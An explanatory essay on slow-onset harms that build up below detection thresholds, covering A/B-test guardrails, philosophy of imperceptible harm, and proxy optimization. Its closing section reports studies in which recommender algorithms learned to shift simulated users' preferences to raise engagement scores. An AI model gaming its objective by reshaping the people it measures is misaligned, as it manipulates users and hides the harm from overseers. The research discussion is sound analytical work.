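# Slow-onset harms from optimizing systems that stay below detection thresholds

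## What a slow-onset harm is and what it means to stay below a threshold

Some automated systems do damage through many small effects, none of which looks like a failure when it occurs. For example, a social media company might update its recommendation feed, the ranked stream of posts or videos in its app, every week. Each update makes the average late-night session 0.4 percent longer. The company's weekly check raises an alarm only at an increase of 1 percent, so all 52 updates in a year pass, even though together they lengthen a one-hour session to about 74 minutes.

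A slow-onset harm builds up over weeks to years from effects that are each unremarkable. An acute failure, by contrast, is a single identifiable event, such as a crash, a leak or a dangerous answer. Feeds, pricing software, trading models and AI assistants could all cause slow-onset harm, but the idea did not start with software. The Clinton White House's *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis* warned that the most devastating environmental effects may come from many individually minor ones over time. Its example was San Francisco Bay, where the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the delta.

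Software companies face a more ordinary version of the same problem. Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* gives the example of fifty product changes in one year. Each slows an app by 5 milliseconds and passes its check, but together they slow it by 250 milliseconds. The example is hypothetical, but Spotify runs thousands of experiments a year and calls the pattern "a real operational concern." Spotify also offers other companies software for tracking such drift, so it has some reason to overstate the problem, though the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

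### Objectives, tests and baselines

An optimizing system has an objective, which is to raise or lower some quantity. The system adjusts its own behavior to do this, or its operators keep adjusting it. Designers often find it hard to measure what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. For example, a music service that wants people to enjoy themselves counts the minutes they play.

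Harm tends to come from what the objective leaves out. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a scheduling algorithm at Starbucks that matched shifts to predicted store traffic. It prioritized cost savings and did not optimize for predictable hours. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship.

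To decide whether to keep a change, companies usually run an A/B test. They split users at random into two groups, give one group the new version, and compare the results. Because the split is random, a difference too large for chance must come from the change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule that Spotify uses. A "success" metric, such as minutes of music played, has to improve. A "guardrail" metric, such as minutes of podcasts, may get worse, but only within a margin that engineers set in advance. Let δ be the true effect on the guardrail metric (negative means worse) and m the margin. The guardrail passes once the data rule out δ ≤ −m, so a real decline of half the margin can pass.

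Spotify also tests for any decline at all. But the rule does not make the experiment large enough to ensure that this extra test will catch a decline of a given size. Every test has a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference it will usually find, and smaller declines mostly look like chance. A real decline therefore passes when it is within the margin and too small for the extra test to detect.

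These checks compare the new version with a baseline, the reference state against which engineers measure change. A fixed baseline stays at one date, while a rolling baseline moves with time. The control group in an A/B test is a rolling baseline because its members use the current product, which already includes every earlier slowdown. Each test measures only the newest change, so fifty checks can pass while the app gets steadily worse.

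Medical researchers call the equivalent problem biocreep. Some drug trials aim only to show that a new treatment is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A and passes, drug C then has only to come close to B. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 such trials and simulated how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the old one. Assuming that 69 percent of new treatments entering these trials are worse, they found that, on average, 52 percent of those that passed would still be worse. The result depends on the assumed starting share and does not establish that patients' care declined from one generation of drugs to the next, but it suggests that a margin alone is weak protection. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress*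 recommends basing the margin partly on the older drug's original placebo trials, which amounts to adding a fixed baseline.

The choice of baseline also determines what counts as harm. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off in the counterfactual, the world without the action. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) quantifies this by subtracting the person's actual welfare from her welfare under some default action, counting negative results as zero, and averaging over what might have happened.

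Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment, but Treatment 2 kills 10 who would have lived without treatment. Comparing average survival does not distinguish the treatments, because the average effect equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Similarly, an A/B test of a feed can show no average change even if the feed harms some users and benefits others equally.

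Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, rejects the counterfactual account in favor of a historical baseline, on which an event harms a person only if it causes her to be worse off than before. The two accounts differ when an event prevents someone from improving. Suppose a teenager's reading would have improved over the year, but a feed kept it at the same level. The feed harmed the teenager on the counterfactual account but not on Zhou's.

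The counterfactual account still requires choosing a default for comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) illustrates this with Batman, who keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin. Robin only misses out on a benefit. But if Robin is Batman's long-serving caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, keeping them looks like harm. For a feed, the default could be life without the app, a feed in date order, or last January's ranking. A user may well be better off than with no app but worse off than with last January's ranking. None of these defaults is neutral, so a claim of harm means little unless it specifies the date or alternative used for comparison.

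### The definition

A harm is slow-onset when three things are true of it:

1. Each effect is unremarkable on its own.
2. The effects persist or compound.
3. People who saw the total all at once would judge it serious.

Environmental law has a similar concept. The California Code of Regulations, under *Cumulative Impacts*, covers projects that are "individually minor but collectively significant" and take place over a period of time. For small effects to add up to a slow-onset harm, they must persist. If each 5-millisecond slowdown disappeared with the next release, the app would never be more than 5 milliseconds slow, even after fifty of them.

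Small effects can also compound, in which case even a complete list of them doesn't give the total. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, define accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. They stress that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. For example, a request for information can become more persuasive once trust has developed, and details a user shared for separate tasks can reveal more when combined.

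Whether a harm is serious is unavoidably a judgment. Applying the definition means comparing the January and December versions side by side, naming the outcome that got worse (such as sleep or money), and seeing whether people object. Many gradual changes will fail this test because their total effect is trivial.

### Three thresholds

A detection threshold is the size an effect must reach before it triggers a statistical alarm, a person notices it, or a legal rule applies to it. These thresholds are separate, so a harm can exceed one while staying below the others.

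Engineers meet the statistical threshold first. Spotify points to features that each add a rare crash, raising the overall crash rate by a fraction of a basis point (a hundredth of a percent). Ordinary variation in the rate hides an effect that small. An alarm can also fail to go off for an effect that engineers have measured precisely, if they set its tolerance above the size of the effect, as in the imaginary feed.

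People also have detection thresholds. In the first week, the feed's update takes about 14 seconds a night from a user, and nobody complains about a loss that small. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) separates the emotional harms of AI into single-turn, multi-turn and long-term ones because the timescale determines whether the person can perceive the harm.

Professional reviewers also miss patterns when they look at one case at a time. Hoffmann describes how the testing organization ETS used voice recognition to catch impostors in English tests that British visas depended on. Over three years the software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. ETS invalidated a test only if two staff members agreed, yet it invalidated more than half of those flagged. This was not a slow-onset harm, because the people who lost their visas noticed at once, but a single tally would have exposed a pattern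 that the reviewers missed. For private matters such as self-harm, there may be no complaints to tally. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends population surveys for harms too diffuse or personal for anyone to report.

Legal rules on reporting AI harms are based on incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives a typical definition of an incident as an event that caused harm or nearly did. The imaginary feed never causes such an event. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models. Under both, developers assess incidents one by one. SB 53 refers to "a single incident," has no provision for adding incidents together, and uses thresholds such as death or serious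 injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage.

As an example of what such rules can miss, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse, and with a user base that large, many would show such signs anyway. But if ChatGPT did make a modest share of them slightly worse each week, this could happen without any single conversation triggering a report.

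### What a slow-onset harm is not

A slow-onset harm and a rare severe event, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, can both be missing from last year's records, so they are easy to confuse. The release is missing because it hasn't happened, whereas the feed's effects happened every week and nobody recorded them as harm.

A latent defect is a fault that has no effect until something triggers it. Gomez and colleagues include the case of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The whole vulnerability existed before anyone used it, and users were not gradually losing privacy in the meantime.

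Some bad effects build up slowly and people knowingly accept them, as patients accept the side effects of a long course of medicine. Whether an effect belongs in this group depends on exactly what people accepted. Engineers who set a margin of 5 milliseconds have accepted a slowdown of that size, but that doesn't mean they, let alone the users, have accepted one that builds up to 250 milliseconds.

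A slow-onset harm differs from deliberate concealment because it can occur without anyone knowing about it or intending it. Hoffmann mentions accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their rankings to favor their own products, and classes such rigging as harm by design. The categories can overlap, though. If a company discovers a drift and hides the finding, it is concealing a slow-onset harm from then on.

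### Hard cases

Some slow build-ups end in a sudden crash. Investment funds can drift into the same positions a little at a time, with no visible loss to anyone, until they all try to sell at once. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) uses a typology that classifies crises by how fast they start and end. A crisis that starts slowly and ends fast is "cathartic." One that is slow at both ends is a creeping crisis, and the paper's examples include bacterial resistance from years of overprescribed antibiotics. On the definition above, the funds' growing exposure is the slow-onset part and the crash is an acute failure. This stretches "harm" to include a growing risk of harm, but that seems worthwhile because the exposure, unlike a latent defect, grows step by step, and there is time to measure it before the crash.

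A harm can also be spread thinly over many people at once. If a billing error overcharges 50 million customers by two cents each in one afternoon, the total is a million dollars and hardly anyone will notice, but the harm isn't slow-onset because nothing builds up. If the error recurred every month for three years, the harm would be slow-onset. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "scalability" for minor harms that become severe across a population and "manifestation latency" for harms that appear only after a long delay. High volume alone doesn't make a harm slow-onset either. At the peak of one episode in the study by Gomez and colleagues, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image could wrong an identifiable person, so the effects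 were noteworthy even individually.

Total harm can also grow while a product becomes safer per use, if use grows fast enough. In a case study on chatbots and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that harmful incidents increased between two periods, but use increased much faster, so the rate of incidents per use fell. The rate is the relevant measure for judging the product's safety, while the total is relevant for judging harm to the public.

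The hardest case is a gradual change that users welcome. Li and colleagues argue that a change in a user is not by itself evidence of harm, since people often use an assistant because they want to change, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. That seems right, so drift alone shouldn't count as damage. But a user's approval is hard to interpret after a long drift. A user who says in December that she likes her feed is judging it by tastes that a year of using it may have shaped, and she might have judged it differently the previous January. If she compares the two versions side by side, knows how much sleep she has lost because of the change, and still prefers December's, then anyone who calls the change a harm needs a better argument than its size.

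## How effects too small to notice can add up to a serious harm

Because each effect in a slow-onset harm is unremarkable, whoever causes the harm has an obvious defense. If none of the steps hurt anyone, how can the whole sequence have hurt someone? Philosophers have worked on this question for decades, mostly with the help of imaginary torturers. The defense goes like this:

1. No single step makes a difference that the victim can perceive.
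2. A difference that nobody can perceive harms nobody.
3. So no single step harms anyone.
4. If no step harms anyone, the whole sequence harms no one.

Yet the victim ends up in agony, so something in the list is false. Philosophers disagree about what.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, starts with a case he calls the Bad Old Days. A thousand torturers each have one victim, who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together they leave the victim in severe pain. Each torturer is plainly to blame, since he has tortured someone.

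Then the torturers reorganize. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, so each can offer the defense above.

Parfit rejects the claim that an imperceptible difference harms nobody. He imagines a thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand men suffering from thirst. Once a hundred people have poured, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and he wouldn't notice the extra thousandth of a pint from one more person. If pain can't lessen without the sufferer noticing, his thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. It would follow that a full pint relieves his thirst no better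 than a tenth of a pint does, which is false.

That is absurd, so either pain can change imperceptibly or steps that each make the pain no worse can together make it worse. Parfit thinks pain can change imperceptibly. He holds that a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more, and that people can be slightly wrong about how much they mind. Each harmless torturer therefore adds a tiny amount of suffering to each of a thousand lives, and the total equals the suffering he caused in the Bad Old Days.

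Parfit knew that many readers would resist this, so he tested it with another case in which only one torturer acts. The victims are already, from natural causes, in about as much pain as 500 turns would produce, and he presses his button once. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong but knew many people who disagreed. He therefore also offered an argument that doesn't depend on imperceptible pain: someone whose act harms nobody by itself can still act wrongly if the act is one of a set that together cause harm. This argument rejects the last step of the defense, that a series of harmless steps must be harmless as a whole.

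The philosopher Julia Nefsky finds the appeal to sets incomplete because it leaves open which acts belong to the set. A torturer whose turn of the dial makes no difference can reply that his act isn't among those that do the harm. Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that Parfit later admitted his more detailed principles for picking out the group excluded the acts he wanted to condemn.

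This difficulty arises only when many agents share the work. The recommendation feed described earlier is like the Bad Old Days, because one company makes all 52 updates. The company therefore can't use the division of labor as an excuse, even if the harmless torturers can.

### Quinn's self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a case involving only one person. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. As *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it, he can't tell adjacent settings apart but can easily tell distant ones apart, and some settings are excruciating. Once a week he may try out and compare the settings. He then receives $10,000 if he moves up by one, but he can never move back down.

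Every week the offer looks good, since he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. If he accepts a thousand times, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

His preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) gives a shorter version, in which he might prefer setting 51 to setting 4, and 103 to 51, without preferring 103 to 4. Quinn didn't think the man was mistaken about any single step. He held that a person can have good reason to take each step, considered alone, and no good reason to take them all.

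Quinn's advice was to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. This is sensible but hard to justify. Suppose the man has decided to stop at 15. When he gets there, nothing has gone wrong, and the offer to move to 16 is as good as the one he accepted last week. On the usual theory of rational choice, he shouldn't turn down something he prefers all things considered. One approach White (2015) considers in *The Problem of Self-Torture* is therefore to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

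The case is especially relevant to slow-onset harm because the man agrees to every step, even though the weekly comparison lets him feel exactly how far he has come. He lacks a reason to stop this week rather than next week. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position with one more bite of food, one more puff of smoke or one more idle hour.

### Must some step make a difference?

Shelly Kagan disputes the first premise. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he finds it hard to take seriously the idea of a pain that gets worse without feeling worse. He also denies that a series of steps can lead from comfort to agony if each step feels exactly like the one before.

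Suppose the victim is asked "Are you in pain?" at every setting. At 0 he answers no. If each setting felt the same as the one before, he would have to answer no at every setting, including 1,000, where he is in agony. So at least one setting must feel different from the one before it.

The difference between one setting and the next may be tiny. Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven at the next. He might feel no difference between settings 66 and 67 when he tries one after the other, yet be able to tell 67, but not 66, from 0. He could then detect the change only by comparing both settings with a third, which is an argument for keeping a fixed baseline.

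Kagan concludes that all such cases involve triggers, steps at which the outcome changes. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the order, but one in 25 causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1/25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so on average she affects one. More generally, if *n* similar acts together do harm *B*, the expected harm of each is *B*/*n*. If that exceeds the act's benefit, a person who cares about consequences shouldn't do it.

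The averaging can mislead, though. Budolfson (2018) argues against this reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes one version of the worry, in which someone who knows about the buffers in a supply chain might be confident that sales are far from any threshold. Her chance of triggering an order would then be well below the average.

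Nefsky raises a deeper objection in her 2011 reply to Kagan, arguing that there may be no precise trigger. If every angler in a village takes one fish too many, the fish population may become unable to replenish itself. But there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't, and so no particular fish whose removal makes the difference. She also imagines a machine that registers only whole kilovolts, while someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Near one kilovolt, the display could change at any moment. When it does, the cause is probably some fluctuation in the machine or its surroundings, and the display would have changed without the last increment.

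*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, answers both examples. Although the word "healthy" is vague, the fish have a definite number of offspring, so each fish taken may make the population slightly worse off. As for the machine, if the fluctuation is held fixed, there must be some lowest voltage at which the display would have changed, so an earlier increment was decisive even if the last one was not.

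Nefsky also objects to the form of Kagan's argument. It resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, but removing enough grains does. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) reports that Nefsky regards this as a paradox everyone has to confront, so Kagan can't simply use it to refute his opponents.

Kagan's remark about ten reports in a hundred becoming eleven seems the most promising solution. Suppose the victim reports pain 0 percent of the time at setting 0 and 100 percent of the time at setting 1,000. The frequency must rise by an average of 0.1 percentage points per step, whatever "pain" means at the borderline and however noisy his individual answers are. So some steps must change how often he reports pain. But this doesn't settle whether every tiny change is a harm. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual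 Obligations*, accepts that one more car trip might raise the sea by a trillionth of a meter but denies that this would make the rising sea any more harmful.

Her own solution, in her dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, is that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. That would explain why people should pour their water into the cart even if no single pint relieves anyone's thirst. It also requires giving up the very natural idea that helping means making a difference.

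These writers agree that the victim at setting 1,000 has suffered a serious harm, but they disagree about how much of it to blame on each step. We can therefore judge whether a year of small changes hurt people by comparing how they were doing at the beginning and at the end, without settling that disagreement.

### Kahn's tyranny of small decisions

*The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), by the economist Alfred Kahn, describes how small choices can add up to an outcome that nobody had considered, let alone chosen. His example was the loss of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. The railroad ran in all weather, but when conditions were good, travelers sensibly used whatever suited them that day, and much of the traffic went to the airline, buses and private cars. The railroad couldn't cover its costs, and the town lost its most reliable link in bad weather.

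Travelers paid for trips but not for having the train available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 residents would each pay $10 a year to keep the train as a backup, and that it loses $60,000 a year. Together they value the backup at $100,000 a year, but the railroad receives none of that, so the service ends. Residents chose only between the train and the bus each day, and nobody asked them whether Ithaca should have a train. Kahn's general point was that a hundred separate choices can produce a large result that the people who made them might have voted against.

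The residents might also have voted to close the line. If they would pay only $3 each, the backup is worth $30,000 to them and closing the line is reasonable. A long series of small decisions isn't evidence of a bad outcome until someone finds out whether people would have accepted the whole change at once.

Parfit has a similar case in which people harm one another directly. Each commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand others by two seconds each. If driving saves ten minutes and all 1,001 commuters drive, the others delay each commuter by 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, leaving everyone about 23 minutes worse off. A commuter who ignores two-second delays will never see anything wrong with driving.

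### When small effects do not add up

Small effects do not always add up to large ones. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses Kagan's distinction between an underlying quantity, such as the water in the cart, and the outcome that matters, such as the men's thirst. The underlying quantity may fail to build up, or it may build up without making the outcome any worse.

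Effects that vary in direction tend to cancel. If each of 52 weekly changes shortens a person's sleep by one minute a night, she ends the year sleeping 52 minutes less a night. If each change is equally likely to add or remove a minute, the expected total is zero and the typical total is about √52, or seven minutes, in either direction. Nefsky uses the same reasoning against the suggestion that a single car trip could worsen a storm because the atmosphere is chaotic. The trip could just as easily make the storm milder, so its expected effect is zero.

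Other effects saturate, meaning they stop growing at some limit. Parfit's cart holds a thousand pints, and the next pint runs down a drain. Harms can saturate too. If a company attempts 100 fees of 50 cents each on a prepaid card holding $20, the first 40 empty the card and the other 60 take nothing. Saturation limits the total harm, but it also makes each fee seem harmless in retrospect, because the customer would still have lost all $20 if the company had attempted only 99.

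Venkatesh describes a related pattern, pre-emption, in which one contributor's withdrawal prevents little or none of the harm because others would cause it anyway. A chemist who turns down a job developing weapons prevents nothing if an equally able rival takes it. Similarly, if other people emit 0.9 tonnes more carbon dioxide for every tonne that one household cuts, each tonne it cuts lowers the total by only 0.1 tonnes.

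Many effects wear off over time. Suppose each week adds one minute to a delay and a share *r* of the existing delay carries over to the next week. The total levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) minutes. If half carries over, the delay never exceeds two minutes. If 98 percent carries over, it approaches 50 minutes. Recovery can also have a limit. A lake that replaces 1,000 fish a year can supply 50 anglers with 20 each indefinitely. If each takes 21, the lake loses 50 fish in the first year and probably more in later years, because fewer fish are left to breed.

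Finally, benefits can offset the harm. If each of a hundred steps costs someone 10 cents and gains her 15, she finishes $5 ahead and has little cause for complaint. If the gains go to someone else, the total is the same, but she is $10 poorer. Even when one person receives both the gains and the losses, the gains may outweigh the losses early in the sequence but not later. Suppose the self-torturer's payment for each step is worth 1 unit to him, and the pain at setting *n* is as bad for him as losing *n*²/200 units. He does best at setting 100, where he is 50 units ahead. He breaks even at 200, and at 1,000 he is 4,000 units behind. The step from 100 to 101 adds 1.005 units of pain for a payment worth 1 unit, so it leaves him only 0.005 units worse off.

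## How optimization produces harms that nobody is measuring

Small effects that vary in direction tend to cancel out, but optimization can make them all point the same way. Suppose the engineers of a video app try 104 changes in a year. Half of the changes shorten the average user's sleep by a minute a night, and the other half lengthen it by a minute. If the engineers keep only the changes that increase viewing time, and those are the ones that shorten sleep, the average user ends the year sleeping 52 minutes less a night. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or recording how long users sleep.

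Optimization can cause harm in at least four ways. The objective may leave out something that matters, or a test may end before the harm appears. A limit on harm can become a target. A system can also raise its score by changing the people whose reactions it measures.

### Quantities left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with each attribute. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot maximizes a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

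Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the optimization could not have settled.

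Their example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources, utility climbs to a peak of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the optimizer continues. When revenue and engagement quality reach 7 and the others have dropped to 1, utility is back at 16. If no attribute can fall below zero, utility ends at about 14.1, while the proxy has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

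An early audit of this feed would be reassuring, because the optimization makes people better off at first. Continuing the same optimization harms them later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimizing the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level.

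In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. He imagines a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness, so optimization ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness is too weak because it holds in both cases, so it can't be what separates harmful optimization from helpful optimization. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

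Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some quantity missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that quantity at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible states keep some missing quantity above its minimum. When only this condition holds, the optimizer will miss the best outcome but may still improve on the present, as it does when the world starts with 2 of each good.

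Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness. For a feed, the test is whether users would be worse off than today if their sleep fell to its minimum, however good the videos became. They plainly would, but the answer is no for many other things a feed's objective leaves out. Both of Neth's results concern the long run and don't show how quickly the harm arrives. Real companies usually stop well before the extreme, because engineers change the metric or users leave. The model is therefore useful for predicting the direction of the pressure, but not for estimating how much damage a particular feed will do in a given period.

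### Tests that end too soon

Suppose a change brings a gain *a* during a test and a harm *b* afterwards. A company that looks only at the test will adopt the change whenever *a* is positive, but the change is worth having only if *a* exceeds *b*.

For example, a game company runs an aggressive sales push. It earns an extra 50 cents per player this month but loses a dollar per player next month because some players quit. Over the two months, the company is 50 cents per player worse off, but a one-month test shows a gain.

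If the company repeats the push every month, then from the second month on it gains 50 cents from the new push and loses a dollar from the previous one. After a year it is $5 per player behind a company that never started. Yet each monthly test still shows a gain of 50 cents, because the control group has also been through the previous month's push, and the twelve test results add up to a gain of $6.

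The company's accountants would probably notice the missing revenue eventually. If the delayed harm fell on the players instead, as lost sleep or savings, it might never appear in the accounts.

Longer tests seem rarely to reverse the results of shorter ones in the figures that companies track. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, describes an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results 95 percent of the time. Researchers at Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This is good evidence against assuming that short tests generally mislead. But two months is a short time for a harm that takes a year to build up, and the comparisons cover only what the companies chose to measure.

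The review lists reversals as more common for changes to content quality or relevance signals, which are a large part of feed engineers' work, and for heavy monetization in games and certain pricing experiments. Even when an effect keeps its direction, its size can change a lot. At Pinterest, adding badges raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first but only 2.5 percent later. An engineer who weighed the early figure against a lasting harm would have overestimated the benefit almost threefold.

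### Limits that become targets

Companies often control harm by limiting how bad any single item can be. Suppose a platform chooses *n* posts, and a post with harm *h* attracts engagement g(*h*). The platform maximizes total engagement, but no post's harm may exceed a limit *c*. If g rises with *h* up to *c*, the platform does best by choosing posts that all have harm *c*. The total harm is then *nc*, and no post breaks the rule.

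A platform can end up promoting harmful posts without looking for them. A filter removes every post over the limit for harm, and the ranking picks the most engaging of the rest, which tend to be just under the limit. Publishers who see which posts do well will then write more like them.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described this pattern in a November 2018 note, reproduced in full in an email from the files of the Dutch health ministry, VWS (2020). Facebook's research suggested that, on average, people engage more with content as it gets close to the line of what the company allows. This was true wherever Facebook drew the line, and even when people said afterwards that they didn't like the content. Sexually suggestive photos that stopped short of nudity got more engagement, as did offensive posts that fell outside the company's definition of hate speech.

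The note gives no figures and doesn't establish how much harm borderline posts do. But Facebook had little reason to invent a finding that reflected so badly on its product. The argument depends on this finding, that g rises near the limit.

It also explains why a stricter rule is a weak remedy. Lowering *c* from 10 to 8 would reduce total harm by a fifth, but posts would then cluster just under 8. On a press call the same day, Zuckerberg proposed showing borderline posts to fewer people instead (Facebook, 2018). In the model, this means subtracting a penalty that grows faster than engagement. If g(*h*) = *h* and the limit is 10, a penalty of *h*²/10 moves the best value of *h* from 10 to 5. For this to work, the company has to score the harm of posts that break no rule, whereas before it only had to check whether a post broke one.

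The margins in A/B tests are limits too. Suppose richer features make an app slower but get people to play more music. Engineers who pick the features that add the most listening time will tend to pick ones that use most of the 5 milliseconds of added delay allowed. The gradual slowdown in Spotify's example would then be a predictable result of selection and not just bad luck.

### Changing the people being measured

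A feed designed to predict clicks can improve by getting better at predicting what users will click or by making users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call the second auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes.

Let the score at time *t* be R(*aₜ*, *θₜ*), where *aₜ* is what the system shows and *θₜ* represents the user's tastes. If *aₜ* affects the user's next tastes, *θₜ₊₁*, then a system that maximizes the sum of scores over time can raise that sum by choosing what to show partly for how it will change those tastes.

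Krueger and colleagues began with simple tests in which an algorithm could accept a lower score now to get a higher one later. In one test, one choice raised the current score by half a point but lowered the next one by a full point, much like the game company's sales push. The researchers wanted algorithms that maximized only the current score, since these have no incentive to change their surroundings, and standard training produced them. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the algorithms often learned to accept lower scores now for higher ones later, although nobody had changed how they were scored.

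The same team built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article made a simulated user more interested in its topic. Adding the outer loop made the predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only when accuracy was above 60 percent, so weaker recommenders looked safe. Krueger and colleagues had built some drift into the simulation, so the result concerns how training can increase drift, not whether real news feeds cause it. They also tried moving the algorithms between separate environments so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

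*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead. The simulated users' tastes shifted with what they saw, and users with certain tastes were easier to engage because their choices were more predictable. The researchers scored each recommender by the users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

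| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An ordinary dashboard would show only the engagement column, where the long-horizon recommender scores highest by a wide margin. Judged by the users' original tastes, it is the worst of the three. The penalized version had about 30 percent less engagement and did far better on both other measures. The researchers chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded, and they warn that real users are more complicated. The simulation shows that engagement can hide such a shift, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

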